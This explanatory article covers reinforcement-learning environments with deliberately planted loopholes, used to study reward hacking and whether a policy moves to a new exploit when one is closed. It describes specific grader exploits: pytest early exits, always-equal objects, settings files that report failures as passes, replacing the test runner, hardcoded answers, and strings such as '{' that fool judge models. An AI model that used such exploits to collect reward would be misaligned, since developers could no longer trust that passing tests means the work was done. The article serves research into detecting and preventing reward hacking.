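# Reinforcement-learning environments with several planted loopholes

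## What is a multi-loophole training environment, and what question is it built to answer?

A multi-loophole training environment is a set of tasks for training an AI model by reinforcement learning, in which the builders have deliberately left several separate flaws. Each flaw lets the model get full reward without doing the task. Because the builders planted the flaws, they can write a detector for each one. They train a model, fix one of the flaws, and see whether the model then does the intended task or exploits a remaining flaw. The direct evidence is mostly from 2026 and comes from small numbers of training runs.

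### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Over many attempts, the robot's behaviour shifts towards whatever has earned reward.

With a language model, the attempts are pieces of text. The model receives a task, such as a mathematics problem or a function to write. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations, so eight samples for the same task will usually differ. A grader then gives each output a numerical score, called the reward. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a rule that compares the final answer with a reference, or a second language model acting as a judge. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights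 so that outputs like the well-rewarded ones become more probable and the rest less probable, and the cycle repeats with new tasks. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning its whole distribution over outputs rather than any single output.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each run lasted 300 steps, and each step used 32 problems with eight outputs per problem, for a total of 76,800 outputs. A judge model supplied the only reward. A rule-based checker also compared each final answer with the correct one, but the policy never received its results. A hidden, sound test like this is called a gold check, and it lets researchers see when the reward does not match real success.

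That experiment, like much current work, uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 and DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model. Older methods train a second network, a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect on each task. GRPO instead compares several outputs for the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. This number, the advantage, determines how strongly the update pushes the policy towards or away from that output. It depends only on the rewards, not on how the outputs earned them. If one output in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the others get nothing, its advantage is about 2.5; if seven of the eight earn the reward, each has an advantage of only about 0.35. If all eight receive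 the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) links this limitation to tasks that are much too easy or much too hard.

### Reward hacking and loopholes

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the grader runs two tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5. A correct function passes, but so does one that returns 2 for the first list and 2.5 for the second without computing a median. Both receive full reward, and GRPO reinforces them equally.

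The flaw here is a loophole, meaning a weakness in the environment or its grader that rewards output that does not do the intended task. The function with memorised answers is an exploit, a particular output that collects reward through the loophole. Reward hacking means earning reward through loopholes instead of doing the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark of programming problems built around this kind of cheating, in which agents can hardcode the test cases or edit the file that contains them.

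Models can behave this way even when they understand the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but, when asked, showed that they knew the user would not want this. Training also seems to matter. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate at which models exploit flawed task specifications.

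How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In the tests behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios built on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the worst of the 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%, but adds that the confidence intervals are wide.

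Loopholes occur in two places. Some are flaws in the reward, where the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle a lagoon endlessly, hitting the same three reappearing targets. The agent broke no rules, but the score did not measure who won the race. A judge model that accepts a meaningless answer has the same kind of flaw. One of the judges that Lyu and colleagues audited marked a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer on 63% of 471 mathematics problems.

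Other loopholes are flaws in the surrounding environment. The scoring rule may be reasonable, but the environment allows something its designers never intended. NIST, the US standards agency, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software. Some agents searched the project's version history and found information about the later state of the code. Checking whether the bug is gone is a fair way to score the task, but the project folder should not have included that information.

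Both kinds are called loopholes, but fixing one requires a new scoring rule, while fixing the other requires a change to the files, permissions or physics. Dharna and colleagues warn that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task. The loophole in the median function could be attributed to the grader, which runs too few tests, or to the environment, which leaves the tests where the policy can learn them.

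### When a patched exploit disappears

Suppose a developer notices the memorised answers. She replaces the two fixed tests with freshly generated ones and trains again from the original model. This time, memorised answers earn no reward. Has the repair worked?

The exploit she was watching has disappeared, which is consistent with three outcomes. The policy may have learned to compute medians, or it may have found a different exploit that she is not looking for. The problems may also have been too hard for it from the start, so that without the exploit it gets almost no reward and learns almost nothing.

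A low average reward reveals a policy that can no longer earn reward, but a policy that has found another exploit can score as well as one that has learned the task. A gold check would distinguish the two. Outside the laboratory, though, developers often have none, and a developer who had a sound, practical test of correctness would normally use it as the grader. Reading the outputs doesn't help much either when a single small run produces tens of thousands of them.

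Episodes of this kind are older than language-model training. A StarCraft II environment rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. Dharna and colleagues recount that after the designers patched this, the agents broke the simulator itself. In a hide-and-seek game, one team won by running away with a wall across an endless plain. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. Later the seekers learned to ride on boxes by exploiting a quirk in the physics engine, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls.

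A new exploit that appears after a patch may not have been caused by the patch, so these cases don't show that closing one loophole drove agents to the next. The box-riding came after further rounds of competition between the two teams, and it might have appeared anyway. Testing this would require a second run in which the first flaw stayed open.

The general worry goes back to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that if a system picks whichever option ranks highest by some criterion, and its designers penalise that option, it may next choose the most similar option that the penalty does not cover. In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to administer heroin. When they penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise all known drugs, it looks into inventing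 a new one, and later it considers paying people to administer heroin on its behalf. After one of these patches, the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish, and all appears well until it becomes capable enough to find an option nobody has ruled out. After her second training run, the developer is in the same position as the programmers during that period.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must be carrying out some kind of search, so that blocking one solution can lead it to a similar one that meets the same criterion. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list all the neighbouring solutions. The problem does not arise in noughts and crosses, where one can check every square. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. The rules of chess define a win exactly, so designers don't need to keep patching a chess program's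 goal.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed in the page's comments, but he took the argument as a reason to look for other designs. He thought a design that maximises a crude target and then excludes bad solutions one at a time looked doomed, and so doubted that sensible people would build one. He may be right about the systems the two men had in mind, but people who build training environments do patch exploits as they find them, and Dharna and colleagues say that environment design is often iterative for this reason.

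The idea differs in one respect when applied to reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky's imagined system surveys its options and takes the best one left, but a policy trained with GRPO doesn't compare its options this way. As Lyu and colleagues point out, training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy happens to produce it and the grader happens to reward it. The next exploit after a patch may therefore be one that the policy already produces fairly often and the grader readily accepts, whether or not it resembles the old one. Experiments are needed to show whether closing one loophole leads a policy to exploit another at all.

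### Planting several loopholes

A multi-loophole training environment contains several planted loopholes, each with its own detector, so that researchers can close one and see whether the policy starts exploiting another. An environment with only one known loophole can't answer this question. If that loophole is the only one, the policy has no other to exploit once it is closed. If there are others that nobody knows about, the policy may switch to one of them undetected.

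Suppose the median task now has three loopholes. The tests are fixed, so the policy can learn them and hardcode the answers. The test file is writable, so the policy can replace the tests with ones that always pass. The grader counts any program that exits without an error as a success, so a program that quits before the tests run also gets full reward. In a first run, all three loopholes are open and the policy learns to hardcode. The researchers then close that loophole and train again from the original model. The table gives invented figures for the share of each kind of output at the end of training.

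| Kind of output | First run, all loopholes open | Second run: policy learned the task | Second run: policy edits the tests | Second run: policy cannot earn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 1% | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Hardcoded answers | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Edited test file | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0% |
| Early exit | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Failed attempt, no reward | 2% | 8% | 8% | 99% |
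| **Outputs earning reward** | **98%** | **92%** | **92%** | **1%** |

A developer who tracked only hardcoding and average reward would see the same figures, 0% and 92%, whether the policy had learned the task or started editing the tests. The other detectors distinguish these two cases. They also identify the loophole the policy now uses, which a gold check alone would not do. The last column shows how a policy gets stuck. When one output in a hundred succeeds, more than 90% of groups of eight contain no success, and GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

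Closing a loophole means changing the environment or grader so that the loophole no longer earns reward. If the closure causes a rise in the use of other loopholes, the policy has migrated. Showing that the closure caused the rise requires a comparison with training in which every loophole stays open, because one exploit can replace another without any closure. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the answer "{" overtook an earlier exploit although the judge had not changed.

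Researchers have begun to build such environments for somewhat different purposes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, made to study how reward hacking emerges during training. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted detectable hacks in an existing set of terminal and coding tasks, so that a program could recognise cheating without human inspection or a judge model. He used the tasks to test frontier models without training them further. Lyu and colleagues came closest to the experiment in the table. They tracked 14 families of worthless answer that judge models may accept, and in four runs with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, they had the grader reject one of the families by rule while the others stayed open.

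## How are several separate loopholes built into one environment?

The environment needs a pool of tasks, a grader with known flaws, a gold check and a detector for the planted loopholes. Most builders use programming problems, because software can run the tests and detect many of the exploits automatically. They then either leave every loophole open on every task, so that the exploits compete, or give each task a single loophole.

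### Tasks, grader, gold check and detector

Builders usually pick hard problems, because an exploit adds little reward for a policy that can already solve the task. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got more consistent reward hacking after they moved to harder programming problems, filtered until Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only about 5%. But a policy that can't solve the tasks earns almost no reward once its exploits are no longer rewarded.

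The grader and the gold check can be two ways of running the same tests. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta scored submissions both ways in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). The reward came from pytest, a common tool for testing Python code. Pytest runs the submitted program and also loads other files that come with it, which opens three loopholes. A submission can end the test run early and signal success. It can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. Or it can add a settings file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

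The gold check runs the solution in a separate process, calls the required function directly and compares the text of each answer with the expected text. A program that exits early returns no answer and fails. An object's custom equality rule doesn't affect a text comparison, and nothing loads the settings file because the check doesn't use pytest.

The Qwen models that Hu and colleagues trained sometimes passed even this check, mainly by hardcoding test cases. Both graders used the same test inputs, so memorised answers passed both. Hardcoding was a fourth loophole that nobody had planted, and a gold check needs its own test cases to catch it.

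The detector has to connect each rewarded output to a loophole. Hu and colleagues counted a confirmed hack only if the detector found one of the three mechanisms, pytest passed the submission and the gold check failed it. Searching the code alone could flag a program whose suspicious lines never run, or one that is correct without them. Relying only on the two test results could flag a program that the stricter gold check rejected for some unrelated reason. The combined rule guards against these false alarms, but it misses the hardcoded answers, which passed the gold check and used none of the three mechanisms.

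### Every loophole open on every task

The three pytest exploits come from a 2025 study by Anthropic. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced the study with open models. All three exploits worked on every problem. Passing the tests counted four times as much toward the reward as using the required format for reasoning.

In some runs, the prompt contained a description of the exploits and a request not to use them. All four models still learned to hack under most of the settings tested. In other runs, two per model, information about the exploits came only from synthetic documents used in an earlier stage of training. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models learned to hack in these runs, but OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20b and 120b did not.

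Hu and colleagues measured each exploit separately and found that the most used one varied by model. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly ended the test run early. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B mostly added the settings file, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B adopted early exits later and used them less. All four models had the same three loopholes, so these differences came from the models themselves or from chance during training.

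This layout suits closure experiments. If researchers close the early-exit loophole, the settings-file loophole still earns reward on the same problem, and the policy can switch to it. Lyu and colleagues used the same layout when they let 14 families of worthless answers compete for one judge's approval. The weakness is that each exploit works on every problem, so a policy can memorise one and repeat it without reading the task. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own environment.

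### One loophole per task

Djinn, a collection of coding problems from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, uses the other layout, with one flawed grader per problem. Each of the 26 exploit types has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader serves as the reference check. According to the documentation, version 0.9 contains 741 problems, an average of 28.5 per type.

The loopholes range from trivial to difficult. One grader skips all the tests if a certain phrase appears in a comment, and another counts skipped tests as passed. In one of the harder loopholes, the grader computes the expected answers only after the submission has run, using inputs that the submission could have altered. Every problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, from which a careful reader could deduce the flaw.

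Each problem also comes with a correct solution and a working exploit, which EleutherAI uses to check the graders. The correct solution must pass both the flawed and the secure grader, and the exploit must pass only the flawed one. The cross-null check runs a flawed grader on exploits written for other loophole types, which it should reject. During training, researchers can track hacking with the reward gap, which is the flawed grader's reward minus the secure grader's.

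One of EleutherAI's questions was whether removing the easy hacking opportunities but leaving the difficult ones would keep reward hacking from emerging. This is close to the question behind multi-loophole environments, but the reinforcement learning never got far enough to answer it. The group worked mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploit types and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

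In EleutherAI's example run, the reward gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of the gap's growth was spurious, because some flawed graders ran too few tests and passed honest programs with bugs. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. In later fine-tuning experiments, it found that GPT-OSS models did so more easily.

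The layout may have contributed. If the types are equally common, an exploit that the policy happens to find works on only one problem in 26 instead of all of them. Unless the policy learns from the hints when to use the exploit, it will be accepted only about 4% of the time. But EleutherAI varied the mixture of exploit types without solving the problem, and nobody has compared the two layouts with the same model and the same exploits.

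The group's later work avoids this difficulty. The code repository for EleutherAI's *Leading Indicators of Reward Hacking* contains a script for GRPO training, but the published results come from supervised fine-tuning of GPT-OSS 20b on ready-made examples of exploits. The group chose fine-tuning because it allowed many more experiments and gave smoother learning curves, and because its reinforcement-learning software had persistent compatibility problems. The pool grew to about 1,200 problems, spread unevenly across exploits, with 125 for skipped tests and only 2 for altered inputs. EleutherAI concludes that its method for predicting hacks still needs testing in real reinforcement-learning runs.

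In djinn, replacing one flawed grader with the secure one leaves that grader's problems with no planted loophole, so the policy can't move to another exploit on the same problem. A closure experiment can therefore only show whether hacking changes on the other problems. A builder could avoid this limit by running several flawed graders on every problem and giving full reward if any of them accepts the submission. Closing a loophole would then mean removing its grader.

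### Exploits that work on only some tasks

In an intermediate design, a task may have several loopholes, but no single exploit works on every task. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, built such environments to train GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They thought a policy would learn a more general tendency to hack if it had to work out an exploit for each problem instead of memorising one or two.

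Their pool combined new coding environments with existing ones, some of them modified. In the environment they call synthetic, different problems test solutions in different ways, so a model can cheat on some by overwriting the test data and on others by reading the expected output and returning it. The only feature the tests share is that each is a command that finishes with an exit code, a number that signals success or failure.

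Yudelson and Ivanov thought this left no exploit that would work on every task, but both models found one by replacing the program that runs the commands with a dummy that always returns the success code. This is called a universal exploit because it defeats the grader whatever the task, and so bypasses all the planted loopholes at once.

The universal exploit did not become dominant, although Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with longer training. GPT-OSS 120b more often overwrote test code or data, or returned expected outputs it had read, and Kimi mostly hardcoded the answers. This fits Lyu and colleagues' point that a high reward alone does not make an exploit spread.

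Neither model had received any description of the exploits, though the researchers ordered the tasks to encourage exploration. GPT-OSS 120b readily learned to hack here, but it had failed to learn the three pytest exploits from documents in the runs by Golechha and colleagues. A wider choice of loopholes may have helped, but the two teams also used different tasks and training settings, so the comparison can't show whether it did.

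The working exploits differ from problem to problem, so anyone running a closure experiment would first need to find out which exploits work on which problems. This is hard for outsiders because Yudelson and Ivanov share their code only on request. They considered it irresponsible to publish environments that cultivate misbehaviour, in case AI companies trained on them by accident.

### Independent loopholes

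Three planted flaws may not be three separate loopholes. Two loopholes are independent if closing either one leaves the acceptance rate of the other's exploit unchanged. For a larger set, let a(j) be the acceptance rate of exploit j in the original environment, and a(j | i) its rate after researchers close loophole i. The loopholes are independent if a(j | i) = a(j) whenever i and j differ. Closing loophole i has worked if a(i | i) is close to zero. The definition covers only how often the grader accepts each exploit, because how often the policy produces it may well change after a closure.

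*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task with loopholes that look independent. Agents had to set up a virtual screen that offers three resolutions. They passed the tests by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process that resembled the real display software, or by replacing the program that lists the resolutions with one that prints the expected text. If the grader checks that the listing program is genuine, the other two loopholes still work.

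The three pytest exploits share a cause, though they look just as separate, because pytest runs the submission's code and loads its files. A patch that rejects objects with a custom equality rule closes only one of the three loopholes. Switching to the stricter grader that Hu and colleagues used as a gold check closes all three. Whether the loopholes are independent therefore depends on how researchers close them as well as on the flaws themselves.

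Loopholes can share a cause that patch counts don't reveal. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares loopholes that models found through reinforcement learning with loopholes found by a method that searches for effective prompts, in simulated settings such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. On average, the two kinds took a similar number of independent patches to close. But when the patches accumulated in one shared pool, many of the prompt-search strategies that had seemed independent failed, while the loopholes from reinforcement learning kept working markedly longer.

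A universal exploit causes a different problem. Its acceptance rate stays the same after every closure, so it satisfies the equation above, and a policy that has learned it loses no reward when researchers close a planted loophole. Training therefore gives the policy no incentive to use the other loopholes or do the task. An ordinary planted exploit may also work on every task, as the three pytest exploits do, but it stops earning reward once researchers close its loophole.

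Builders can check for both problems before training by running every exploit against every patched version of the environment. The table shows this check for the earlier median task, with its three planted loopholes. It also includes a universal exploit, which replaces the test program with one that always reports success, and a correct function for comparison. The acceptance rates are invented.

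| Output | Original | Fresh tests for each grading | Test file locked | Full test report required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded answers | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Edited test file | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Early exit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Replaced test program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct function | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Locking the test file and requiring a full report each stop only one planted exploit. Fresh tests stop hardcoding, and they also stop test editing because the grader writes them over the file that the policy edited. If a developer uses fresh tests to close the hardcoding loophole, she can't learn whether the policy would have moved to test editing, because test editing no longer earns reward either. To find out, she needs a narrower patch, such as a rule that rejects the memorised answers.

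The replaced test program passes in every column, so it is universal. The last row guards against patches that are too strict. Zhong and colleagues found that this row needs more than one correct solution. On KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics processors, they tested each patch with a single reference solution, and some patches blocked a legitimate way of compiling code that the reference solution did not use.

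Djinn's cross-null check leaves one loophole open at a time and confirms that exploits of other types fail, whereas this table closes one at a time and confirms that the other exploits still work. The two checks are equivalent if a builder combines djinn's graders as described above, giving reward when any one of them accepts. If each exploit passes only its own grader, removing one grader cannot affect the other exploits.

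Zhong and colleagues ran a related test on a larger scale. In their method, one model attacks a grader, another patches it, and a solver confirms that honest work still passes. They then collected exploits from public reports and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, try each one on the patched graders. The success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The KernelBench tasks they used all share one grader, so an exploit that tampers with the grader's clock works on every task, and one patch stops it everywhere. Terminal Bench has separate tests for each task, and its exploits have fewer causes in common. The researchers tested the final graders after many patches, so the results don't show which patch stopped which exploit.

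No such table can include an exploit that nobody has thought of. In one KernelBench task, the score was the reference program's running time divided by the agent's. An attacking model that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the grader reported a 93,862-fold improvement. In 49 attempts without access to the grader's code, models never found this exploit. So builders also have to examine rewarded outputs during training. EleutherAI provides a tool that does this by using a language model to pick out submissions that seem to exploit a bug other than the planted one.

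### Which loophole did an output use?

Researchers need a rule for labeling outputs that fit several descriptions, even when the loopholes are independent. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) give each output exactly one label: hack, correct or other. Their data come from 325 training runs with two Qwen3 models, of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on LeetCode programming problems. They built two environments from the same pool of problems, each with one loophole. In the first, the prompt mentions a test function without showing it, so the model can write its own, and the grader will run it. In the second, the weak part of the grader runs only the examples that appear in the prompt.

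The reward rule is the same in both. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either a full set of hidden tests or the loophole's weaker check. A correct solution and a successful exploit therefore both earn 3.5 points. The hidden tests help determine the reward, so they are not strictly a gold check, but they still separate correct programs from exploits.

The hack labels do not follow the reward exactly. In the first environment, a correct solution counts as a hack if the model also wrote a test function so weak that it would pass a placeholder. In the second, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every visible example and fails every hidden test beyond them. A partly correct algorithm that passes the examples earns full reward, yet Deng and colleagues label it "other". Among programs that passed only the examples, such algorithms were fairly common and clear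 hardcoding was much rarer, though it eventually dominated. The strict rule keeps honest mistakes out of the hack count. To study migration, however, researchers also need to know how much reward came through each loophole, which these labels do not show.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) allows overlaps instead. Its dataset contains 3,632 recorded hacks from 331 command-line tasks, sorted into 11 categories, and a single attempt can belong to several. The category counts add up to 6,447, or about 1.8 categories per hack. The largest category, with 2,243 hacks, covers solutions that pass the tests without any real logic, and another covers 1,071 hacks that fabricate the expected output. A program that only prints the expected output could fall under both. The categories describe what the agent did rather than the flaw that let it succeed, so no single patch would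 prevent every hack in a category.

A detector that gives each output only one label can make a policy seem to switch loopholes when it has only stopped using one of them. Suppose 80% of a policy's outputs both edit the test file and exit early, and either trick alone would earn the reward. If the detector checks for test editing first, it records 80% test editing and no early exits. Researchers then lock the test file, and the policy stops editing it but still exits early. The detector now records early exits in 80% of outputs, up from 0%, although their true rate has not changed. Lyu and colleagues' detectors work in a fixed order of this kind. Hu and colleagues' detector returns every mechanism it finds, so it would have recorded early exits at 80% both before and after the lock.

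Researchers can also settle an ambiguous case by regrading the stored output on each patched version of the environment. If the reward disappears when they close one loophole, the output depended on that loophole. If the reward remains when they close either loophole alone but disappears when they close both, either exploit would have been enough to earn it.

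## How are loopholes made comparable in difficulty and payoff?

Closing a loophole is a fair test for migration only if the policy could realistically have learned another exploit. Suppose researchers stop rewarding hardcoded answers on the median task. If the policy exits early only once in 100,000 outputs, a run of 76,800 outputs will contain fewer than one early exit on average, and GRPO can't reinforce an exploit that never appears. If the run ends without early exits, the researchers learn almost nothing about whether the policy would have adopted an exploit it could realistically find.

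The experiment also fails if early exits are much easier to learn than hardcoding. The policy will then settle on early exits in the first run, so closing the hardcoding loophole will change nothing.

How easily a policy learns an exploit depends on how often the policy produces it before training (propensity), how often the grader rewards it when it appears (acceptance rate), and how far one reward moves the policy (the value of a reward). Under GRPO, the value of a reward depends on the rewards of the other outputs in the group. Loopholes can therefore differ widely in difficulty even when every accepted output receives exactly one point.

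### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues defined exposure as propensity multiplied by acceptance rate, and predicted that a policy would first exploit the loophole with the highest exposure. If the policy produces N outputs per training step, an exploit with propensity p and acceptance rate a earns an average of N × p × a rewards per step. Their runs had 256 outputs per step, so an exploit with a propensity of 2% and an acceptance rate of 50% would earn about 2.6 rewards per step. All exposures below are in rewards per step.

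The experiment needed exploits that the policy produces often enough to matter. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely gives worthless answers on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses to the candidate problems fell into any of the 14 exploit families. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the 14 families together would have earned about one reward every 36 steps. The researchers therefore made the policy more likely to produce exploits by planting them in the data for a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning.

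### Seeding exploits in a Latin square

The fine-tuning data consisted of 2,000 of the model's own correct answers. The researchers replaced some of these with fixed strings, one for each family. The string for empty symbols was "{", the one for reasoning openers was "Thought process:", and others were various statements that the answer was correct. Each family's string replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples.

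A Latin square is a grid in which each treatment appears once in every row and once in every column. Here the rows were three versions of the fine-tuning data, and the columns were three randomly drawn groups of families.

| Version | Group A: five families, including answer explanations | Group B: five families, including "Thought process:" | Group C: four families, including "{" |
|---|---|---|---|
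| Seed 0 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Seed 1 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Seed 2 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

A judge accepts "{" at the same rate in every row, while the policy's tendency to write "{" changes with the dose. If only the judge mattered, the same family should come first in all three versions. The drawback is that the strings together replaced about a quarter of the examples, far more than one would expect in ordinary training data.

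The researchers measured both factors before training. For acceptance rates, they submitted each string to each judge as the answer to 471 problems. They used the exact strings because a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for the family. For propensities, they drew 4,000 samples from each fine-tuned model on each set of problems. If a family never appears in those samples, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence, but its exposure could still be as high as 0.19.

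Four core judges ranged in weakness from R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which a policy had already exploited in other researchers' work, to xVerify-0.5B-I, which accepted any given string on at most 0.4% of problems. Three other judges served only to test whether the results carried over. There were also two pools of problems, hard ones that the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts and easy ones that it had solved five to seven times.

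The 36 main runs comprise 24 core runs (four judges, two pools and three seeds), nine runs with three additional judges on the hard pool (three seeds each), and three controls without planted strings. Every ten steps, the researchers sampled 200 answers and counted those that belonged to a family and failed the gold check but that the judge approved. They considered exploitation to have begun when a family's share had risen by at least five percentage points and was still that high at the next evaluation.

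### Which exploit came first

Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 runs, and the first exploit had the highest exposure in all 12. The table compares exposure with simpler scores. AUROC, in the last column, is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited family scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is what chance would give.

| Score | Runs in which the first exploit scored highest | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
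|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank families | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. Acceptance rate alone still has a high AUROC, because a policy can't gain reward from a string that the judge always rejects, and both acceptance rate and exposure rank such strings low. Exposure does better than acceptance rate mainly on strings that the judge readily accepts but the policy seldom writes, such as "{" in seed 1.

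A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted how exploitable it was. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B graded the policy's ordinary answers more accurately than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the older model. On the hard pool, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three seeds and the less accurate one in a single seed.

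The evidence that propensity has a causal effect is weaker than the evidence for the ranking. In the core runs, exploitation followed in 0 of 112 cases at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. This trend was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). All three seeded runs that matched the controls led to exploitation, and none of the controls did.

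Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. Lyu and colleagues fitted the formula log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x, where t is the step at which exploitation begins and x is the exposure. This is close to t = 280/x, so doubling the exposure roughly halves t. For example, the predicted step is 138 at an exposure of 2 and 67 at an exposure of 4. The 90% prediction window is wide, from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it.

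The formula makes sense if exploitation starts after a roughly fixed number of rewards. The exploited families had collected between 234 and 804 rewards. No family with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in any main run. Among the seeded runs on hard problems, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 where some family reached an exposure of 1.92, and in none of the eight where no family did.

### Two exploits at a time

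Six later runs tested exposure more directly. Each had only two planted families and a total dose of 3% to 3.8%. The researchers chose pairs in which one exploit had the higher propensity and the other the higher acceptance rate, and they recorded the predicted winner before training. In the table, each range covers two runs, and the winning exploit comes first in its pair.

| Judge | Exploits | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | First exploitation |
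|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that an "advanced algorithm" confirmed the answer | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | Steps 50 and 60 |
| | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | Step 40 in both |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | Steps 50 and 60 |
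| | Fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | |

The exploit with the higher exposure came first every time, although it was weaker than the other exploit in its pair on one factor. It was the more frequent exploit in the first two pairs and the more readily accepted one in the last pair. Exploitation began inside the prediction window in all six runs, but early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The prediction covers only the first exploit, and in three of the six runs the other one took over later.

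The researchers trained a policy only if its highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest and the ranking held up when they resampled the measurements. They dropped one planned pair because its ranking was too unstable. The six runs therefore show that a clear lead in exposure predicts the first exploit, but not how close two exposures must be before the first exploit becomes a matter of chance.

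The 12 main runs with exploitation also share starting points, as each began from one of three fine-tuned policies. Counting each starting policy once gives nine cases, including the six later ones. Exposure ranked the first exploit correctly in all nine, acceptance rate alone in two, and propensity alone in four. By this stricter count, exposure's advantage over propensity alone is no longer statistically significant.

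### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems. In seven of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the problem pool, only the run on hard problems led to exploitation, and the reverse never happened. Some families on the easy pool did not spread despite exposures of up to 9.4, nearly five times the level at which exploitation could begin on hard problems. Judges accepted 14.7% of the worthless answers on each pool.

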